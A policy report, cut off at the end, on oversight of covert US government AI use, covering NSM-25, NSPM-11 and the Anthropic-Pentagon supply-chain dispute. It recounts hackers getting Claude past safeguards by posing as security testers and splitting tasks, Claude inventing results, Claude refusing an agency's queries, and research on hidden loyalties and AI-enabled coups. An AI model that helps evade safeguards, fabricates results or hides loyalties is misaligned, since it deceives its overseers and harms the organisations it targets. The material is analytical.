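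- infer someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervision
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

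Two of these bans covered only unlawful conduct, so they added little to existing law. None of the bans mentioned covert action. The list did not prohibit an agency from using a model to pose as thousands of voters in another country, although the framework also prohibited uses of AI that broke American or international law.

Agencies could adopt a second category, "high-impact" uses, if they took precautions. A use was high-impact if the system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, for example, national security, safety, privacy, international norms or democratic values. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. The framework presumed that some uses met it, including:

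- identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist or another kind of security threat
- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI alone
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that could make it misbehave, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure

The last item on the list would probably have covered a covert cyberattack by an AI agent that wrote its own code. The list did not include influence campaigns aimed at foreigners, so an agency that ran one would have had to decide for itself whether the campaign threatened democratic values. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covered autonomous weapons.

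Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its purpose, benefits and possible failures in writing, test it under realistic conditions and train its operators. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system, but only "to the extent practicable". Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review it periodically and make clear who was accountable for its decisions.

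Agencies also had to have a process for senior leaders to approve uses of AI that could harm American foreign policy or the country's reputation. This approval was the closest equivalent to the political judgement the 303 Committee used to make. But an agency's own leaders decided when it was needed, and they did not have to ask the State Department.

The agencies had 180 days to put the safeguards in place, so the deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office.

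### Officers, boards and waivers

Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI Governance Board, unless it already had them. The officer, or someone the officer chose, chaired the board. Its members came from agency offices including legal, budget, cybersecurity and privacy, and from the people who would use AI in their work. The board had to remove obstacles to using AI and manage the risks.

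The chief AI officer had the same mixed role and more power. The officer promoted AI within the agency, checked that the agency followed the rules, and could exempt a system from the safeguards. Under the framework, the officer could also carry out the evaluation that was meant to be independent of the system's developers.

To waive a safeguard, the officer had to explain in writing why applying it would increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations, or gravely damage national security. Each waiver lasted up to a year and was renewable. The officer could not delegate this decision or waive the bans.

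NSM-25 also created an AI National Security Coordination Group, made up of the chief AI officers of 11 agencies, including the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. Its job was to harmonise policies on buying, approving and testing AI, and it reported once a year to the president's national security adviser on how well the agencies' AI efforts fitted together. It was not a standing review body and had no authority to examine a particular operation.

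### Who would have seen the records of a secret use

Under the framework, agencies had to apply the same bans and safeguards to covert uses of AI as to any other use, but they did not need extra approval for covert uses.

Most of the records stayed within the executive branch. Each agency sent the national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, including their purposes and risks, and had to report any waiver to the adviser within three days. The public would have seen the number of waivers, the unclassified part of any bans an agency had added, and whatever the agency's civil liberties officers could publish about their own work.

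Congress's one regular source of information was the annual reports of privacy and civil liberties officers, which under a 2007 law go to congressional committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The officers had to describe every waiver in these reports, though agencies could leave out details to protect sources and methods. An agency that waived a safeguard was therefore more likely to attract attention in Congress than one that decided its use of AI was not high-impact, which kept that use out of the inventory.

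Even a complete inventory would have listed types of use rather than individual operations. An entry for a model that writes in foreign languages could have covered both diplomatic cables and propaganda. A log would distinguish them, but the framework did not specifically require agencies to keep one.

NSM-25 also exempted the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. If an official there had run an AI influence campaign, as Oliver North ran his supply network, the safeguards would not have applied.

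### NSPM-11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" at once, although the rules meant to replace them were not due for another 90 days. The new policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models without delay.
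- Adaptation: they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security requires it.
- Assurance: they must test their systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable. Suppliers must not be able to switch off or alter a system that the military depends on.
- Accountability: they must respect civil liberties, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for seeing that they do.

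NSPM-11's accountability clause bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Like the 2024 bans, the clause does not restrict covert influence abroad. NSPM-11 also does not mention international law.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. An agency would need some kind of log to do that well, but the public text does not require it to keep the log for an outside reviewer.

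NSPM-11 does not name a standing body to review individual uses of AI. It also does not mention the boards, inventories or coordination group from 2024. Agencies may have kept some of these, and other federal rules still require chief AI officers.

Agency heads must report certain exceptions to a rule about ending contracts with uncooperative suppliers. They must report them in writing, within 30 days, to the president's national security adviser and his science and technology adviser. This requirement is not a form of review, because the reports do not cover how an agency uses AI.

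### What was due by October 2026

Trump set deadlines of 90 and 120 days for most of the detailed work. These are the items that matter most for review:

| Item | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary | 3 September | Not specified, but earlier versions were |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director | 3 September | Not specified |
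| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | No |
| Joint strategy for managing AI risks | Pentagon, NSA and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Yes, after White House review |
| Common testing methods | Pentagon, NSA and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | "Where appropriate", after White House review |

The governance policy could change the most, because it was to include reporting requirements. The budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of departments that sets security rules for national security systems, were to match the policy to the civilian rules as far as appropriate. Under the White House's *Memo 25-21* (2025), civilian agencies must have a chief AI officer and manage the risks of high-impact uses, so a policy that followed it closely would restore part of the 2024 system. The common tests could show whether a model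 reliably follows instructions, but not whether the instructions were lawful or wise.

It is unclear whether officials finished the governance policy, the annex, the strategy or the tests on time. The annex could exist without anyone outside the government knowing.

There also appears to have been no public report by early December that the Pentagon had issued the revised weapons directive, though this does not prove that it missed the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a memorandum of 30 November about a new command for drones and other unmanned systems, but did not mention a revised directive. The command's leaders wanted it to begin operating by October 2027, and noted that the defense secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

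The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that NSPM-11 put the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what the term means and favoured updating the definitions over replacing them. The definition will determine which systems get a senior-level review, much as the meaning of "traditional military activities" determines which operations need a finding.

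The directive has a bigger gap for covert action because its 2023 version does not apply to cyber capabilities. A model that breaks into networks or runs fake accounts therefore needs no review under it.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how the directive works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the department's review process for any particular weapon. Congress has since given itself a little more information through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which covers notification when the department waives the directive's requirements.

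Until new rules arrive, agencies have their own directives. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has revised its AI policy so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI". The policy covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and cannot override the law or government-wide policy. But government-wide policy no longer includes the 2024 bans, so fewer waivers would conflict with it.

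A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September requires software teams to record which AI models and versions they used to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records could help an investigator trace a faulty program, but they would not show what an officer later did with it. Nothing suggests that the instruction came from NSPM-11.

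### Speed and command responsibility

The administration's first argument for NSPM-11 is that agencies need to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. The memorandum blames bureaucracy for slowing adoption while rivals built military AI with little regard for human oversight. The argument has some merit, since a soldier under attack gains nothing from a better model that is still waiting for a risk assessment. But the 2024 framework already let an agency waive a safeguard that unacceptably obstructed critical operations, and agencies usually have time to assess a covert influence campaign.

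The other argument is that commanders rather than committees should answer for what AI does. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for using AI lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The official added that a human had always been "in the loop" under Directive 3000.09. That overstates the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that can be met without a person approving each strike.

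Command responsibility has an advantage over committee review because a commander who must answer for a system has a reason to learn its limits, while a committee's approval can give everyone involved an excuse. But somebody outside the chain of command has to find out what happened before anyone can be held to account. The chain of command also offers little protection when an improper order comes from the top, as it did in Chile in 1970.

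Within days, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, published *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objected that NSPM-11 gives agencies almost no guidance on protecting people's rights, while the previous framework had specific bans and safeguards. That is accurate, though the governance policy could still supply some of the missing detail. EPIC also noted that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens too. This may be loose wording, since a president's memorandum cannot cancel constitutional rights, but an official who wanted more freedom could read it narrowly. Neither reading helps foreigners abroad, who are the usual targets of covert action.

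In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze how a new weapons directive might endanger American troops. He warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents that would lead the United States to lose its bases or overflight rights.

Other outsiders were more positive. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire technical talent. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz gave separate assessments and also found much to approve of.

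Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks NSPM-11 treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements and sets a precise standard for AI systems. In practice, he writes, an agency should test a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. He cautions that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and expects the agencies to build those means, including independent evaluation. NSPM-11 orders common tests and, if Congress provides the money, a test range. It does not require independent evaluators, whereas the 2024 framework required them where practicable.

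Nguyen also contrasts the new in-house testing with Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body. Biden did rely on one for voluntary tests of companies' models before public release, but NSM-25 already made agencies responsible for evaluating the models they wanted for their own national security work.

His main reservation is that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance. He argues that Congress should put the ban and the accountability rules into law. The history of NSM-25 supports his argument, because another president withdrew it less than 20 months after it was issued.

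Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents made humans in the chain of command responsible for AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Horowitz is probably right about the stated principles, but the public procedures for applying them are mostly gone. He also doubts whether people will trust this White House to enforce rules on itself, given its claims about executive power.

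### The five questions

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026), public text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI in national security systems. Each agency decided which of its uses were high-impact. | AI across the national security agencies, but no particular use has to go to a reviewer. |
| Information | Agency boards saw evaluations. The national security adviser received inventories and waivers, and Congress learned of waivers. | The governance policy was to set reporting requirements. |
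| Independence | Low: agency officials reviewed their own agency's systems. | Lower: commanders and agency heads are responsible for their own compliance. |
| Power to stop | Agencies were to reject systems whose risks were too high, but their AI officers could waive safeguards. | Only the chain of command can stop a use. |
| Follow-up | Continuous monitoring, annual inventories and annual review of waivers. | Annual review of agency guidance, not of individual uses. |

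### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition agency); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

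Trump directed the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

This makes it a body for dealing with industry. Its announced task gives it no authority to approve an agency's use of AI, read the logs or stop an operation. Its members would also be a poor choice for that work. Clayton heads the intelligence agencies, and NSPM-11 makes him partly responsible for getting advanced models to them quickly. Michael comes from the department that runs the military's secret influence and cyber operations.

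Clayton could still ask the intelligence agencies how they use AI in secret, and he may now have better technical advice. But he could already ask them as Director of National Intelligence, and like the Intelligence Oversight Board, he would report any abuse to the president.

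## What AI companies can see of covert state use

None of the public American rules since June 2026 requires anyone outside an agency to look at a particular use of AI. The company that built the model is outside the government, and sometimes it already has a log of how the model was used. How much the company can see depends mostly on whose computers run the model. In 2025, the American company Anthropic caught hackers, apparently working for China, using its model Claude on servers that Anthropic could monitor. But when the US military uses Claude on classified networks, Anthropic cannot read what anyone asks Claude to do.

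### A spying campaign on the company's own servers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The campaign was espionage rather than covert action, but sabotage run through the same service would probably have left similar traces.

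The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours. An agency that worked this way could truthfully tell a review committee that an officer had approved every major step, even though nobody had watched most of the operation.

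The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It later improved the software that flags suspicious use. Anthropic could read its own logs without anyone's permission, whereas Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner took ten months to get disputed papers from the Foreign Office.

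Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers question whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but its public report does not give the evidence for this, name the victims or include technical traces that other security teams could check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends AI for cyber defence. But the company volunteered that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have stolen passwords that did not work. The detection and the bans are easier to believe than the exact percentages or the attribution.

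Even with the logs, Anthropic saw only part of the operation. It acknowledged that it "only [had] visibility into Claude usage", and it found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for later work. If those teams used a different model, Anthropic would not have seen what they did.

### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense has used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The best public account of what Anthropic can observe of this use is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the department.

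| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | Anthropic can monitor and investigate them | Anthropic cannot view them |
| Harmful use | Safeguards detect some of it in real time and may intervene | A monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores |
| Stopping a user | Anthropic can ban the account | Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down |
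| Usage policy | Anthropic can enforce it technically, at least in part | The policy is only a term in a contract |

The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and mostly learns what its customers choose to tell it.

These facts come largely from statements to the court by Anthropic, which wanted to show that it could not sabotage the military. But the department had strong reason to dispute them. It originally warned that the company might have a backdoor into the model, but offered no evidence and then dropped the claim. The risk scores may be useful to a reviewer because they show that a classified system can hold a record of suspicious requests even when the supplier cannot read it.

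Other suppliers may have different arrangements. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but his remark does not establish what OpenAI can see.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, it relied on its contract terms. By January 2026 the terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Neither would have barred covert propaganda aimed at a foreign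 public.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". According to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He called this an "approval role" in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had asked for any control beyond its usage policy. If the department had agreed to such calls, though, a company would have been able to approve or refuse some military operations in advance.

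News reports also linked Claude to the raid that captured Maduro. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a firm that supplied software to the military, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. The court's order does not name the operation, so it does not confirm that this was the Maduro raid. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop its technology from being used, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Yet Michael's memorandum justifying the government's measures against Anthropic cited the episode as part of the company's "hostile posture". A supplier that cannot see operations may have to ask another contractor about them, and it will be less likely to ask if officials treat the question as hostile.

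On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He warned that if it refused, he would exclude the company as a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

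In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. Her order left the department free to change suppliers, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she wrote the department "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace". In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

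The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second designation covers manipulation by "any person". The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malice.

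Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court also gave weight to two earlier episodes. In one, Claude turned down queries from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible operation would violate its terms. The judges accepted the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

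That fear is reasonable in principle, but the evidence for it in this case is thin. The refusals described in the California ruling happened at a public health agency using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The court also found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software, because the company has to train a new model, which the department then tests. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. If training a model gives a company dangerous influence over it, the same objection applies to every supplier.

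On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now the department may exclude the company from its contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider measures. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

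### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 turned part of the department's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

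The sentence leaves it unclear whether the government could also approve a shutdown. The White House fact sheet applies the prior approval requirement to disabling, degrading or modifying a system. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* takes the clause to mean that a company cannot withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own.

The clause sensibly aims to keep soldiers from losing a system in the middle of an operation because of a faulty update or a commercial dispute. It probably changed little for Claude Gov, which Anthropic already could not switch off. It matters more for models that suppliers host themselves, because it would remove the power Anthropic used against GTG-1002.

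A second clause requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors, and agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

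The memorandum does not specify whether a pattern of conduct includes asking about operations or criticising them in public, so a cautious supplier may avoid both. The policies include the ban on unlawful surveillance, so a company that refused to help with such surveillance could argue that it was following the memorandum. But the agency it had refused would make the first decision about its contract. Neither clause prevents an agency from showing logs to its supplier or requires it to do so.

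### Should a company be able to object?

The government's main argument, in the words of acting attorney general Todd Blanche quoted by MeriTalk, is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president, and legislators can question his officials, but neither has much power over a company's chief executive. A company with a veto would have more power over an operation than the intelligence committees do. It would also know less than the diplomats and intelligence officers who planned it. A company might block an operation because it disliked the president who ordered it, and help with a similar one under his successor. It might also refuse the use of its system when lives depended on it.

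Anthropic accepted much of this. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei acknowledged that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. The department's authority over military decisions is a good reason for it to buy from someone else, but it does not justify telling contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

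The case for letting suppliers object depends on who decides what "lawful" means. In secret work, the executive's own lawyers usually decide, and people outside the executive may never get to test their answer. The supplier may be the only outsider who knows the system is in use and how it is likely to fail, and the president cannot dismiss its staff as he can his own officials. Facebook's executives had a similar role when they complained to the Pentagon about the fake anti-vaccine accounts it was running.

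But Facebook could see those accounts on its own service. On a classified network, a supplier like Anthropic does not know enough to object to a particular operation unless somebody tells it. It can only refuse certain kinds of use in advance. That lets the company keep to its principles, but the department can take the work elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised the same concerns.

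### What a supplier can and cannot replace

A company that runs the model on its own servers can do some of a review body's work very well. It has the log and staff who understand it. It can stop a user without waiting for a minister or committee, and watch for the same user returning under another name. It does not owe its position to the leader who ordered the operation, though a company with government contracts may still hesitate to act after seeing how the administration treated Anthropic.

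An AI company cannot judge whether an operation is authorised or wise. GTG-1002's operators posed as honest security testers, and an American officer working under a signed presidential finding might look just as suspicious in a log. The company has no right to see the finding, question the officer or ask an ambassador what would happen if the operation leaked. It also sees only how its own model is used, and an agency could avoid all suppliers by running an open-source model.

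When a model runs on a classified network, its supplier can no longer see the log of its use or stop an operation. The supplier can still warn customers before delivery about what the model does badly, and train the model to refuse some requests. Those refusals remain after delivery, but they are a crude control because the model usually cannot check whether a user's statements are true.

A supplier could be more useful as a witness for a real review body. Its engineers could explain to legislators or inspectors how to read a log, or whether a model could have done what an agency claims. On 20 November 2026 Trump made this harder with an executive order on federal contractors. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that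 officials judge to be privileged. A committee can still question an AI company, but the agency it is investigating will know what it asked for and may be able to withhold some of the answers.

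## Proposals to review covert AI use like covert action

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that American law should treat the government's secret use of AI much as it treats covert action. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) proposes a statute modelled on the law on presidential findings, and two Senate bills of 2026 contain similar but weaker rules. Other researchers have asked what would help if the leader who signs the findings is the one misusing AI. These proposals mostly concern the decision to use a system, but an AI agent can do a great deal after that decision, so reviewers would also need a way to check its work.

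### The double black box

Deeks's title refers to two kinds of obscurity. Classification hides an agency's decisions from legislators, judges and the public. When an AI system contributes to a decision, its workings also hide the reasons, often even from the people who built the system. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article summarising the book, she argues that officials will not fully understand their own decisions and that outsiders will find those decisions even harder to check.

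*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, explains that an agency's lawyer can ask an officer why he chose a target, but may be unable to find out which factors an AI system weighed or what data a contractor used to train it. Some treaties and statutes assume that a person will make a particular judgement, so it may be unclear whether the agency can use a machine to make it. Deeks also expects power to shift towards engineers, who decide which outcomes a system should favour and may have no training in law or policy.

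In her example, which predates today's AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some of the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises such surveillance. She thinks this kind of mistake will become common.

Covert use of AI will also make it harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake. After an American drone strike kills civilians, outsiders may not know whether the CIA or the military carried it out. If an AI system helped choose the target, investigators must also work out whether to blame the developer, the contractor who adapted the system or the officer who relied on it. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

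She suggests that AI may weaken two of the informal checks on secret work, leaks and disagreements between agencies. This is probably because an operation with fewer people has fewer who might object or talk to a journalist.

The opacity of AI hinders review more for some covert uses than for others. A reviewer needs to know why a model recommended a missile target, but can assess propaganda written by a model by reading it. For much covert influence work, secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to review than opacity.

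### A covert action law for AI

Deeks's main remedy is a framework statute, a law that sets the procedure for a whole class of decisions without deciding any one of them. Her proposals include:

- a requirement that the president sign off on high-risk uses of AI in national security
- reports to Congress, modelled on those for covert action, offensive cyber operations and the use of military force
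- a ban on AI in nuclear command and control
- a process in which several agencies review high-risk AI tools together, modelled on the ones Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations
- a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Congress, with permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security
- a board of independent experts with access to classified information

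She wants Congress to at least require reports if it cannot agree on a statute, and she thinks the executive should set up the cross-agency review either way.

Such a law is an attractive way to regulate covert use because it could apply to a type of AI system no matter which agency runs it. If it classified covert influence by AI as high-risk, a network of AI personas would face the same review whether the CIA or a military command ran it, which is not the case now. But the law would achieve little if it let each agency decide which of its own uses were high-risk, as the 2024 framework largely did.

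Reviewing the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel, a civil liberties lawyer at the Brennan Center, welcomed reports to Congress but questioned whether the covert action model fits AI. She pointed out that the existing laws on notice assume separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that helps run a battlefield may operate around the clock, so Congress would have to specify which of the system's decisions or failures must be reported. It is also unclear what legislators should receive. They could ask for training data, an inventory of outputs or simulations of the system at work, but their staff may not be able to evaluate any of these.

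A joint committee's permanent staff would partly address the doubt about expertise. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that Deeks defended her approach on practical grounds in a 2026 lecture, arguing that people agree more easily on procedures than on what the government may do, and conceded that none of the available checks is perfect. Her argument leaves open what should trigger a report on a system that never stops running. The covert action law offers a partial model, since it requires the president to report any significant change to an operation. A law on AI could count new tools, new targets or a tenfold increase in scale as significant changes.

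The president's signature could become a formality if agencies had hundreds of high-risk uses of AI. Their lawyers would probably group these uses into broad categories, much as officials in the 1970s wrote "worldwide" findings.

Patel also doubted Deeks's call for "radical transparency" about how the military intends to use AI, because agencies could satisfy it with boilerplate. She preferred more specific duties, such as reviewing the agencies' annual AI inventories to declassify as much as possible. Less than a year later, Trump rescinded the memorandum that required those inventories. Her other suggestions included minimum staffing for the offices that protect civil liberties and direct reporting from those offices to congressional committees. These would survive a change of president only if Congress put them into law. She was sceptical that suppliers would restrain the government, since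 AI companies were pressing it to adopt their products.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose closing several gaps in the covert action law to help the United States reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want this reassurance because a frightened rival might attack first. Congress could set a deadline for being notified, in place of "a timely fashion", and stop presidents from restricting a finding to the Gang of Eight for more than 180 days. It could also require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force.

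They warn that laws written with soldiers in mind may not cover AI at all. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon.

### Leaders who use AI against rivals at home

Most of these proposals assume that the president will obey the law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines what happens if a leader does not. Its starting point is that people who seize power have needed many others to cooperate, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might not need that cooperation.

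The report describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group could keep exclusive control of the most powerful capabilities, such as cyberattack and weapons design. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and access to advanced capabilities for more than one institution.

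Much of this argument depends on AI systems more capable than any that existed when the report appeared. It may also overstate the value of human refusal as a check, since CIA officers carried out Track II despite their doubts. But those officers kept some records and later testified, so they provided some check even though they obeyed.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders to break important laws, even from someone with authority. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and worry particularly about governments using them.

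Such an agent would not refuse all covert action, because American law permits it when the president has signed a finding. It might refuse to pose as thousands of American voters, since the covert action law forbids covert influence on politics inside the United States. Cases are harder when legality depends on something outside the conversation, such as whether a finding has been signed, because an officer could lie to the agent about it.

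Patell and Guest add that developers cannot yet reliably make models follow written principles. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can also remove its refusals cheaply. They therefore suggest monitoring and audits whenever someone removes a restriction, and limiting the unrestricted version to a few people. Removing a restriction is a separate, identifiable act of the kind that existing notice laws handle well, so a review body could ask who approved it and why. The Pentagon would probably resist built-in refusals, given its arguments in the Anthropic case.

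### What Congress has drafted

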